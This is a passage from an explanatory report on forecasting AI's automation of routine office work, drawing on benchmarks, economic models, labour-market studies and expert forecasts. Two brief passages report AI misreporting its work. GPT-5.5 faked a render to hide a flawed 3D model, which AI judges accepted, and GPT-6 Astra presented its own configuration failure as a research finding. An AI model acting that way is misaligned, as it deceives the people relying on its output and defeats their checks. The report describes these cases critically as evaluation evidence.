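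Most of the index's projects are design work, such as architectural drawings, 3D models, animation and video, so it measures routine work less well than its name suggests. Nearly half of the early failures were of amateur quality, which is a much bigger problem in a ring design than in a payment record. The typical project also takes more than 30 times as long as a 20-minute claim. The index therefore almost certainly understates how well AI would do at routine office work. But 36 percent of the failed projects were incomplete, and 18 percent had corrupt or wrongly formatted files. Both faults would matter just as much in a claims office. The index also excludes projects that require direct contact with clients, so it leaves out customer service.

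The researchers also tried replacing the human evaluators with AI judges. The judges ranked the models in the right order but accepted almost three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as the human evaluators had, and about two and a half times as much of Opus 4.8's. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. To notice this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which AI does badly. An AI judge should do better on an insurance payment, since it can compare the amount with the policy, but an employer should test that before relying on it.

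### One organization's own work

Epoch AI later turned Ho's trials into a regular test based on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to find the relevant information and use the same tools as the staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models in October against the standards they would apply to an employee. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six newer or comparable models, including those two, met the employee standard.

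Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had submitted them, so a score of 65 percent does not mean that AI could do 65 percent of the work. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment or learning a house style from examples. For instance, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch AI designer had drawn a simple one.

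GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities. The same kind of mistake could easily happen in routine office work. For example, an AI system that processes insurance claims might report that a customer has no policy when it had failed to connect to the policy database.

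The score also leaves out some work that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Chart-making was probably among the most routine tasks in the set. If the group keeps dropping tasks once AI can do them, the average could stay near 65 percent for years while AI takes over more of the work. Forecasters should therefore count the dropped tasks as well as track the score.

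### Twenty steps at 99 percent

Routine work often consists of many easy steps, and small error rates add up. Suppose a claim takes 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole claim is right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Nearly one claim in five would contain an error. The table shows how quickly the result changes with the reliability of each step.

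| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| **99%** | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| **99.9%** | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

To get 99 percent of 20-step claims entirely right, the AI would need to succeed at 99.95 percent of steps.

Errors are rarely independent, though. GPT-5 tended to fail repeatedly on the same METR tasks, and an AI that makes most of its mistakes on a few difficult claims will get more of the other claims completely right. The MIT results also suggest that the calculation is too pessimistic for some work. If longer tasks were just longer chains of independent steps, an AI with an 82 percent success rate on one task would succeed only 14 percent of the time on a task ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues found a much smaller drop. The calculation fits best where the AI has to pass information through several programs and cannot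 go back to correct an earlier step.

### Error detection and the cost of checking

An insurer can tolerate many errors if it catches them cheaply. Ordinary software can flag a payment above the policy limit or a repair dated before the accident. Suppose the AI processes 10,000 claims and gets 82 percent of them right, and automatic checks flag 90 percent of the wrong claims and 5 percent of the correct ones. A clerk then has to redo 2,030 claims, and 180 errors get through.

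Whether this saves money depends on what the errors and the clerk's time cost. Suppose, as before, that a claim costs $30 and takes a clerk 20 minutes to process and 5 to check. The AI costs $1 per claim. For simplicity, assume that clerks make no mistakes.

| | Clerk's time per claim | Cost per claim | Errors per 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clerk does everything** | 20 minutes | $30 | 0 |
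| **Clerk checks every claim and redoes the wrong ones** | 8.6 minutes | $14 | 0 |
| **Clerk redoes only flagged claims** | 4.1 minutes | $7 | about 180 |

The AI cuts the clerks' work by more than half even if they check everything it does. Relying only on the automatic checks halves the work again, but this saves money over full checking only if each missed error costs the insurer less than about $375. If each one costs more than about $1,250, the insurer would be better off without the AI than with only the automatic checks. Because errors on windshield claims cost less than errors on injury claims, the same AI could settle windshield claims alone while a person still checked every injury claim.

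Clerks make mistakes too, which helps the case for AI. But people who check work that is nearly always right tend to stop paying attention, as they do when supervising a self-driving car.

When a person checks everything, automation pays if

cost of AI + cost of checking < success rate × cost of human work.

In the example, the left side is $8.50 and a clerk costs $30, so an AI that was right only 28 percent of the time would break even. If checking took as long as doing the work, even an AI that never made a mistake would lose money. Freelance design is much less favorable than claims processing. At the median price of $200, a success rate of 16 percent justifies spending at most $32 on the AI and checking combined. If the AI used the full $30 allowed at the launch of the Remote Labor Index, $2 would be left for the client to check the work.

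METR has tried to measure this kind of break-even point, which it calls the expenditure horizon: the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The task was research rather than clerical work, but in METR's earlier tests AI tended to have an advantage on small, simple jobs and lose it on large, difficult ones, a pattern that favors routine work.

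### Testing an AI on past claims

An insurer can run its own test instead of relying on these. It can give the AI a random sample of last year's claims, including any rambling letters, and compare the results with the files. If the AI handled 300 claims without an error, the same rule of three that applies to crashes would give 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 1 percent. A clerk who spent five minutes on each claim could check all 300 in 25 hours.

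It is therefore much easier to establish when AI can do a particular kind of office work than when it can drive, at least for the employer that holds the files. An outside forecaster usually cannot run such a test and has to combine the published scores with evidence of what employers are doing.

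## Estimating how fast employers adopt AI and what happens to jobs

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78 percent of American firms used some form of AI in November 2025, but their executives estimated that it had cut their employment by only 0.09 percent over three years.

A claims office shows how capable software can have a small effect on jobs. Suppose AI can do 70 percent of the work in such offices, insurers that handle 30 percent of all claims use it for that work, and it halves the time the work takes. Clerks' hours then fall by

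0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 10.5 percent.

If cheaper processing also brings in 4 percent more claims, the fall is only about 7 percent. Tests of AI's ability mainly help estimate the first number, while the others depend on employers and their customers.

### Exposure measures

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The most widely used measure, from *GPTs Are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2024), gives a task a score of 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. According to Anthropic, office and administrative occupations score 90 percent on this scale. A perfect score would not mean that an occupation was about to disappear, because if AI made every task exactly twice as fast, the same amount of work would still need half the people.

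Anthropic then looked at which of these tasks people give to its model, Claude. It counted a task as covered if it appeared often enough in work-related use, with full weight if Claude did it automatically and half weight if a person worked alongside. Coverage was 75 percent for computer programmers and 67 percent for data entry keyers, with customer service representatives in between. For computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, it was 33 percent, compared with 94 percent on the theoretical scale. A model could speed up authorizing drug refills, for example, but Anthropic has not seen Claude do it. Legal limits, specialized software and the need for human checks could explain such gaps.

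Coverage is a closer measure of adoption than the theoretical score, but it can be too high. A task could count as covered because a minority of employers use Claude for it heavily, even if most still have people do it, so a figure of 67 percent does not mean that Claude does two-thirds of the country's data entry. Coverage can also be too low, because it leaves out other companies' models.

Today's technology could in theory automate more than half of American work hours, according to McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us*. NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* divides this into 44 percent for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps, and 13 percent for robots. Only the 44 percent is relevant to office work. McKinsey's researchers do not present the estimate as a forecast, and they write in *The next competitive edge in business?*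 that full adoption could take decades.

Economists have made such lists before. Anthropic cites a prominent estimate that companies could move about a quarter of American jobs abroad, but ten years later most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. The estimate may well have been right about which jobs could move, but it did not measure whether or when employers would want to move them.

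### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu turned exposure into a ten-year estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started with the share of work that AI could affect, about 20 percent when weighted by pay. He then assumed that employers would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of this work within ten years, a share he took from a study of computer vision. Experiments with writing and customer support suggested that AI saves about 27 percent of labor costs where people use it. Since labor makes up a little over half of the total cost of the work, the overall gain is

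0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.66 percent.

This is a gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. The multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small cost saving in one activity raises national productivity by the size of the saving times the activity's share of the economy. Leaving out the last factor in the multiplication gives the labor saved, about 1.2 percent of all work.

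Newer inputs change the answer greatly. The table below substitutes them one at a time. The exposed share becomes McKinsey's 44 percent. For the profitable share, the table uses 60 percent. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* reports that AI produced acceptable work in 47 to 73 percent of MIT's text-based tests, depending on the job type. Using 60 percent is generous, because acceptable work is not always worth automating. The last row assumes that AI saves half the labor cost. That is the top of the range the chief executive of TaskUs, a customer support company, has given for support costs, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*.

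| | Exposed | Profitable | Labor cost saved | Labor saved overall | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Acemoglu's inputs** | 20% | 23% | 27% | 1.2% | 0.66% |
| **More exposure** | 44% | 23% | 27% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| **More of it profitable** | 44% | 60% | 27% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| **Larger savings** | 44% | 60% | 50% | 13% | 7.1% |

The productivity gain in the last row is more than ten times Acemoglu's. None of the changes is extreme, but errors in the inputs multiply, so doubling three inputs makes the estimate eight times as high.

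Some recent evidence supports a low figure. Krass describes a newer MIT study that found computer vision worth adopting only for work that accounts for less than 4 percent of American pay. Replacing Acemoglu's first two inputs with 4 percent gives a gain of just under 0.6 percent. But computer vision is a poor guide to office software, because a company may have to build and train a vision system for a single factory, while an insurer can rent a language model and share its development costs with millions of other users.

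For office and administrative work alone, a forecaster could use the 90 percent exposure score. AI would then save 5.6 percent of the labor with Acemoglu's other two inputs, or 27 percent with the highest ones in the table. To halve the labor, employers would have to automate about three-quarters of the exposed work and save about three-quarters of the labor on it.

Other methods, or the same method with other inputs, give different estimates. Yotzov and colleagues cite Misch and colleagues, who adapted Acemoglu's framework to Europe and got 1.1 percent over five years. They also cite Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, who thought generative AI could raise American labor productivity by 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years.

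Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, so the method is less reliable for the large changes that would matter most. It also leaves out new products, new kinds of work and faster scientific research. Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2023, but he applied them to a decade in which AI has already improved greatly.

A more serious problem for forecasting office jobs is that a national average can hide a collapse in one occupation. If bookkeepers earn 1 percent of all pay and AI does half their work at negligible cost, national productivity rises by only about 0.27 percent. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore consistent with two occupations of that size losing half their work within ten years. The calculation also cannot produce a date, because the profitable share that the forecaster enters already assumes a ten-year period.

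### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products and adopting those products, and they think people and organizations set the pace of adoption. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish having access to AI from relying on it. By 2025, many people had tried chatbots but used them for only a small part of their working hours.

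An insurer would face much the same obstacles. If AI settles a claim in seconds but the finance department releases payments once a week, the customer waits almost as long as before, so the insurer has to reorganize both departments to get the full benefit. Its policy database may be thirty years old and accessible only through a screen designed for clerks, and AI has been much worse at operating such screens than at writing software. The insurer also remains liable for a wrongly refused claim even if AI made the decision, so it has good reason to keep a person signing off on decisions.

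Which tasks stay with people longest affects both pay and employment. Krass describes work by Autor and Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher, on two kinds of clerk over the past 40 years. Computers took over the simpler parts of an accounting clerk's job and left the problem-solving, so there were fewer accounting clerks but they earned more. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled parts of their work and kept the counting and weighing. Their numbers grew while their wages fell. AI is now taking over mostly the simpler part of claims work, which suggests that there will be fewer claims clerks and that they will earn more.

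AI could spread faster than electricity did, for several reasons. Employers don't need new buildings or vehicles, since office workers already have computers and an internet connection. An insurer whose AI works well on 1,000 claims can usually give it 100,000 the next month, whereas a robotaxi company needs another car for about every 24 extra daily rides. AI can also help employers adapt to it, such as by writing the software that connects it to an old database.

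New firms can avoid the problem by designing their procedures around AI from the start. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger British firms were more likely to use AI, but after they accounted for other differences, firm size and directors' ages predicted AI use more reliably than firm age. A new insurer also starts with few customers, so it could take years to win enough business to affect employment at established insurers.

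Companies' use of AI agents has grown extremely fast. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) measured it on OpenRouter, a service that connects millions of users to more than 400 AI models. The study counted tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and classed them as agentic if the model ended its response by calling another program, for example to search a database.

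| | Sept. 2025 | Dec. 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 | Sept. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic tokens (trillions) | 1.8 | 5.6 | 39 | 120 | 371 |
| Share of all tokens | 8.5% | 21.5% | 50.6% | 63.8% | 76.8% |

The number of tokens used for agent tasks on OpenRouter grew about 200-fold in a year, doubling roughly every seven weeks. The work agents did probably grew much less. Requests that OpenRouter classes as agent tasks use about five times as many tokens as ordinary requests, and a third of the tokens in a recent sample went to coding. OpenRouter also handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use. Still, given these figures, it seems unlikely that businesses will take decades to begin using agents seriously.

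Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that large insurers with old systems and heavy legal liability will adopt AI slowly. Their argument is much weaker for work that a company already outsources, such as customer support. The company has separated that work from the rest of its business and written down what counts as good service, so it can switch to an AI supplier when the contract ends.

### How many employers use AI

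Estimates of AI adoption have differed by more than a factor of ten. In late 2025, Yotzov and colleagues found that 78 percent of American firms used AI, while the figure in the Census Bureau's regular business survey was 18 percent. McKinsey's figure was 88 percent of organizations. Surveys differ in their questions and in which firms they cover. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list that included text generation, image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and counted a firm as a user if it used any of them. A firm where one person drafts advertisements with a chatbot therefore counts the same as one where AI answers every customer.

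Hours of use are more informative than the share of firms using AI, because once most firms use some AI, that share can barely grow, even if the amount of work AI does keeps doubling. Across the four countries in the survey, executives used AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week, and 28 percent did not use it at all. The share of British firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent in less than a year, while their executives' weekly use rose by about half.

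Customer support has a much more direct measure of automation. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) describes a report by the software company Cresta, according to which AI resolves 9 percent of support conversations without a person and shares another 76 percent with people. Cresta sells AI to call centers, so its figures may not represent the whole industry. But they suggest that most support work has passed the first threshold for office work, in which AI assists, while only about a tenth has passed the second, in which AI does the whole task unaided.

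### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest sign that AI is affecting jobs comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI and tracks employment by age in each group since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, covers employment through June 2026. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable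 gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

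Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that other researchers disagree about the cause. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work, which is common in the same occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after accounting for remote work. AI probably explains part of the 19 percent, but a forecaster should not attribute all of it to AI.

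The data on graduates' unemployment are more reassuring. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in demand for graduates. However, more of them may have taken jobs in less exposed occupations, which would widen the gap in the payroll data without raising unemployment.

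### The national figures

To look for AI's effects on the whole labor market, the Budget Lab, an economic research center at Yale, tracks how quickly the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT appeared. Brookings explains that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of people in the most exposed occupations should fall. Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail* reports that the mix had been changing about as fast as it did when offices adopted personal computers and the internet. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's analysis of October 14, 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

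However, national surveys cannot detect small effects. Anthropic estimates that its comparison, which uses the same government survey, could detect a difference in unemployment of about 1 percentage point between the workers most exposed to AI and those with no exposure. It found no clear difference. Young people did become about 14 percent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, but that result was barely statistically significant.

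Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that job-finding and job-switching rates fell more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for others. The same workers increasingly changed what they did within their existing jobs. The Budget Lab's measure of occupational mix would not capture this change, because a claims clerk who now spends the day checking AI decisions is still counted as a claims clerk.

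### Agents and job postings

Borri and colleagues studied whether companies affected by AI agents advertise fewer jobs. Few companies publish how much they use agents, so they inferred it from share prices. For each company, they measured how strongly its shares had moved with the weekly growth of agentic tokens on OpenRouter over the previous 26 weeks. They then counted the job postings of 1,784 listed American companies.

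Job postings grew 2.1 percent less over the next six months at companies whose sensitivity to agents was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average company and one in the top sixth. In a second test, Borri and colleagues used each company's sensitivity from just before September 29, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable agent. Before the release, postings at more sensitive companies showed no significant difference. Over the six months after it, they grew 4.7 percent less for each standard deviation of sensitivity. The effect was concentrated in junior and mid-level jobs, with no significant change for senior ones.

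The weak point is the use of share prices. Companies with higher sensitivity were later more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings, but only by 1.4 percentage points per standard deviation of sensitivity. Makers of consumer durables had the highest sensitivity, and the estimated effect on postings was largest in health care. Neither industry is an obvious place for office agents to have their first effects. The timing of the effect and its concentration in junior jobs fit the payroll evidence, but its size is very uncertain.

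Job postings are also volatile. In September 2026, Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at 29 percent, down from 40 percent in July. Forecasters should not read much into a change over a few months.

### Call centers

Call centers are a better test for routine office work, because many of their conversations follow a script and agents have been handling them for years. Revelio Labs estimates that worldwide call center employment is 5.3 percent below its peak of December 2023. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only eight of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, all in the last two years, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call center jobs used to grow in step with other office work, but since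 ChatGPT's release they have stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing.

Call center employment in the Philippines seems to contradict this. It nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Some economists think AI will continue to help. Fortune (2026) describes a translation tool on eBay that raised international exports by 17.5 percent, and the economist Emma Harrington suggests AI could make it similarly easy to hire support staff across borders.

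But much of the Philippine growth came before ChatGPT, and some of the jobs replaced ones in richer countries. If a company closes an American call center with 1,000 workers and hires 900 in Manila, employment rises by 900 in the Philippines but falls by 100 worldwide. AI that makes foreign workers easier to understand could speed up such moves for several years, so Philippine employment could keep rising until AI can handle most of the calls itself, and then soon fall.

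### Why the studies can all be right

The gap among young workers is large, but it affects a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the Stanford sample, and the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI accounted for about two-thirds. If young workers are spread across occupations like everyone else, those in exposed occupations are about 5 percent of all workers. A 19 percent shortfall among them amounts to less than 1 percent of total employment over three and a half years. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the Budget Lab could easily miss it, especially if many of these people found work elsewhere.

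Hiring also changes long before total employment does. Suppose 15 of every 100 claims clerks leave each year and their employer needs 7 percent fewer clerks, as in the example at the start of this section. The employer can then hire 8 people instead of 15. Hiring falls by almost half although nobody loses a job, and most of the people who would have been hired are young. Layoff counts don't include this drop. Clubic reports that American companies blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025. OpenAI's Sam Altman has acknowledged that some of those companies would have made the cuts anyway.

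The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before most of the growth in agents, and their answers covered all their staff together. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked executives about different kinds of work. They too found little overall job loss, but they also found a decline in routine clerical roles. Borri and colleagues compared companies with one another. If the companies most affected by agents advertise fewer jobs and others hire the same people, total employment need not change.

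At the rates observed so far, employment in an occupation would take well over a decade to halve. Call center employment has been falling by about 2 percent a year and would take more than 30 years to halve at that rate. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations has been falling by 3.8 percent a year and would take about 18 years. To halve within ten years, employment would have to fall by 6.7 percent a year, about three times the recent rate in call centers. Both declines have been getting steeper, so a tripling is quite possible.

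## Using expert surveys, forecasting panels and scenarios

How fast office employment falls depends on AI systems that do not exist yet and on how employers use them, so forecasters also look at what other people expect, which varies widely. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027. That spring, the median expert on LEAP, the panel that also forecast robotaxis' share of ride-hailing, expected general AI to arrive in 2050.

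### LEAP on work hours and general AI

In LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours in 2030. The researchers have since roughly doubled the baseline that panelists saw. The forecast is therefore less precise than it looks, because an expert who expected ninefold growth would have answered 18 percent from the old baseline and 37 percent from the new one.

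Assistance on that scale would not change employment much. If AI saves 27 percent of labor costs where people use it, as Acemoglu assumed, helping with 18 percent of hours would save about 5 percent of all labor.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts two questions about general AI. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that it exists. The experts also said when they would expect this if it does happen, and their median answer was 2050. That date is a conditional median, so it leaves out the 20 percent chance that this does not happen this century. Multiplying the 80 percent chance by the 50 percent chance that a median implies gives an overall chance of about 40 percent by 2050.

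| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057, seven years after the date people usually quote. This estimate is approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, but their conditional median was slightly earlier, at 2047.

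These dates are probably too late for forecasting office automation, because LEAP's definition of general AI requires far more than routine office work does and because the panel has been slow to adjust to recent progress. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to reach 80 percent success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. If METR's latest trend applies to that measure, AI has already reached that level. The panelists' views are moving toward the evidence, though. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely rank with electricity as a "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 percent in nine months.

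### Economists and AI specialists on three scenarios

A forecast about jobs combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the economy, and asking only about jobs doesn't show which of these forecasters disagree on. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about them separately. Their respondents included 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, and 38 superforecasters, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, gave the probability that each would fit best, and then forecast the economy under each one.

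- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work, including all customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers.

AI counted as capable of a task if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person, even if nobody was using it. In the rapid scenario, AI can therefore do routine office work by 2030, but widespread adoption could come much later.

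The main economic measure was labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62 percent in February 2026. HCAMag, a magazine for human resources managers, lists the economists' median forecasts for 2050.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economists' average probability** | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| **Superforecasters' average probability** | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
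| **Economists' median for participation in 2050** | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

Labor force participation would fall even with slow AI progress, largely because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in the rapid scenario to AI, or about 10 million jobs. For 2030, the economists' median forecasts of the participation rate were 61.5 percent with slow progress and about 59 percent with rapid progress. The economists also expected AI to raise economic growth only modestly. Their most common reason was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did.

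AI specialists in this sample expected only slightly faster progress than economists did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that AI specialists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62 percent, and economists gave them 61 percent. The sample may be unusual, because only about 3 percent of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

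Labor force participation is a poor measure of office automation, because a claims clerk who becomes a nursing assistant is still in the labor force. Respondents also ranked groups of occupations by expected change in employment between 2025 and 2030, which is more useful here. The economists put general and keyboard clerks and other clerical support workers near the bottom, with machine operators and assemblers. They expected business and analytical jobs to grow slightly as a share of the labor force, from 20.4 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2030. Economists who forecast a stable labor market can therefore still expect fewer clerks.

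By November 2026 AI could finish software tasks that take a person about a week, so it seems to have passed the slow scenario four years early, at least on software. Economists therefore probably gave too high a probability to slow progress (39 percent) and too low a probability to rapid progress (14 percent).

Correcting those probabilities would change the economic forecasts relatively little. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the study's finding that only 5.2 percent of the variance in the forecasts lies between the scenarios. For example, the median participation forecasts for 2050 differ by only about four percentage points between slow and rapid progress, but within the rapid scenario, the economists' combined forecasts have an 80 percent range of about 45 to 65 percent. Learning how employers, workers and governments will respond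 would therefore remove much more of the uncertainty than learning in advance how good AI will be.

### A public tournament and a survey of employers

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts from anyone who registers and from five professional forecasters, who must explain their reasoning. It publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so the figure can change within days of new evidence. In October 2026 the median forecast was for American employment to be 1 percent above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5 percent below it in 2030 and 4 percent below it in 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3 percent over the decade without accounting for AI, so the forecasters seem to expect AI to reduce employment by around 7 percent by 2035.

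The forecasters expect large job losses among lawyers, financial specialists, sales representatives and software developers. For some other occupations, their forecasts differ from what the exposure scores suggest. They expect only a mild decline among teachers, who have high exposure, because parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. They also expect robots to replace more warehouse workers by 2035, even though warehouse work has low exposure to language models.

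One forecaster used photographic process workers, who developed and printed film, as a comparison for how quickly automation might reduce employment. Their numbers fell by half between 2010 and 2015, after digital cameras had already made most of their work obsolete. That is 13 percent a year, compared with a recent decline of about 2 percent a year in call centers. This suggests employment in an occupation could take around five years to halve even after its main task has lost most of its value. A company that outsources customer support could move faster, but an occupation also includes the slowest employers.

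Metaculus rewards accuracy, so its forecasters have a reason to say what they believe. That incentive is weaker for 2035 forecasts, which won't be scored for nine years. The medians also don't show the risk that matters most to many readers. One professional forecaster expected mass unemployment by 2035 on average across the possible scenarios, while the published median shows a modest decline in employment.

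Employers know things that forecasters don't, such as whether they plan to replace the clerks who leave next year. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,500 large employers in 55 economies. These employers expect five broad trends, including technology and population growth, to create 217 million jobs worldwide by 2032 and displace 128 million. They expect AI to be the largest single cause of both, with a net gain of 0.4 million jobs, or about 0.03 percent of world employment.

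That tiny figure could easily mislead someone forecasting office work, because it is the difference between two large numbers, and the jobs gained and lost are of different kinds. Employers expect clerical roles to decline the most, with the largest losses among cashiers, stock clerks and administrative assistants. They expect the five trends together to add the most jobs in farming, construction, nursing, and serving food and drink.

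The survey is better evidence about which jobs will decline than about how fast. Few companies have firm staffing plans five years ahead, and a manager may not want to forecast layoffs even in a survey. The survey also leaves out companies that do not exist yet, and some of those may employ far fewer clerks and take business from today's employers.

### Anthropic's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the American economy to 2030, built for Anthropic's research institute. The model treats each job as a bundle of tasks. AI helps with some tasks and takes over others, which raises output and displaces workers, who then have to look for jobs in other occupations. Unemployment depends largely on how quickly they find those jobs.

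The results depend on what the user assumes about AI and its adoption. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* In the extreme scenario, it actually affects about half of the tasks that cognitive workers do. NDTV Profit's *Claude-Parent's Stark Warning* adds that AI replaces the worker on 90 percent of those tasks and that no new cognitive tasks emerge to replace those lost. Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic* gives the results for the substantial scenario.

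| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annual economic growth** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Employment in cognitive occupations** | little change | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| **Unemployment among cognitive workers** | about 3% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The "cognitive" category covers far more than routine office work. Inc. Russia reports that it includes managers, lawyers and salespeople, and accounts for 62.4 percent of American workers. A small percentage fall across the whole category could therefore include a large fall among clerks.

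Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely each scenario is, but they surveyed 10,980 American adults about how capable AI would become and how much people would use it. The median respondent expected use to reach 40 percent of what AI could do. Entering the median answers into the model gave a 4.2 percent fall in cognitive employment, close to the substantial scenario. This is a reasonable way to make public opinion consistent, but most respondents have no special knowledge of AI or employers' plans.

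### Forecasts from AI companies

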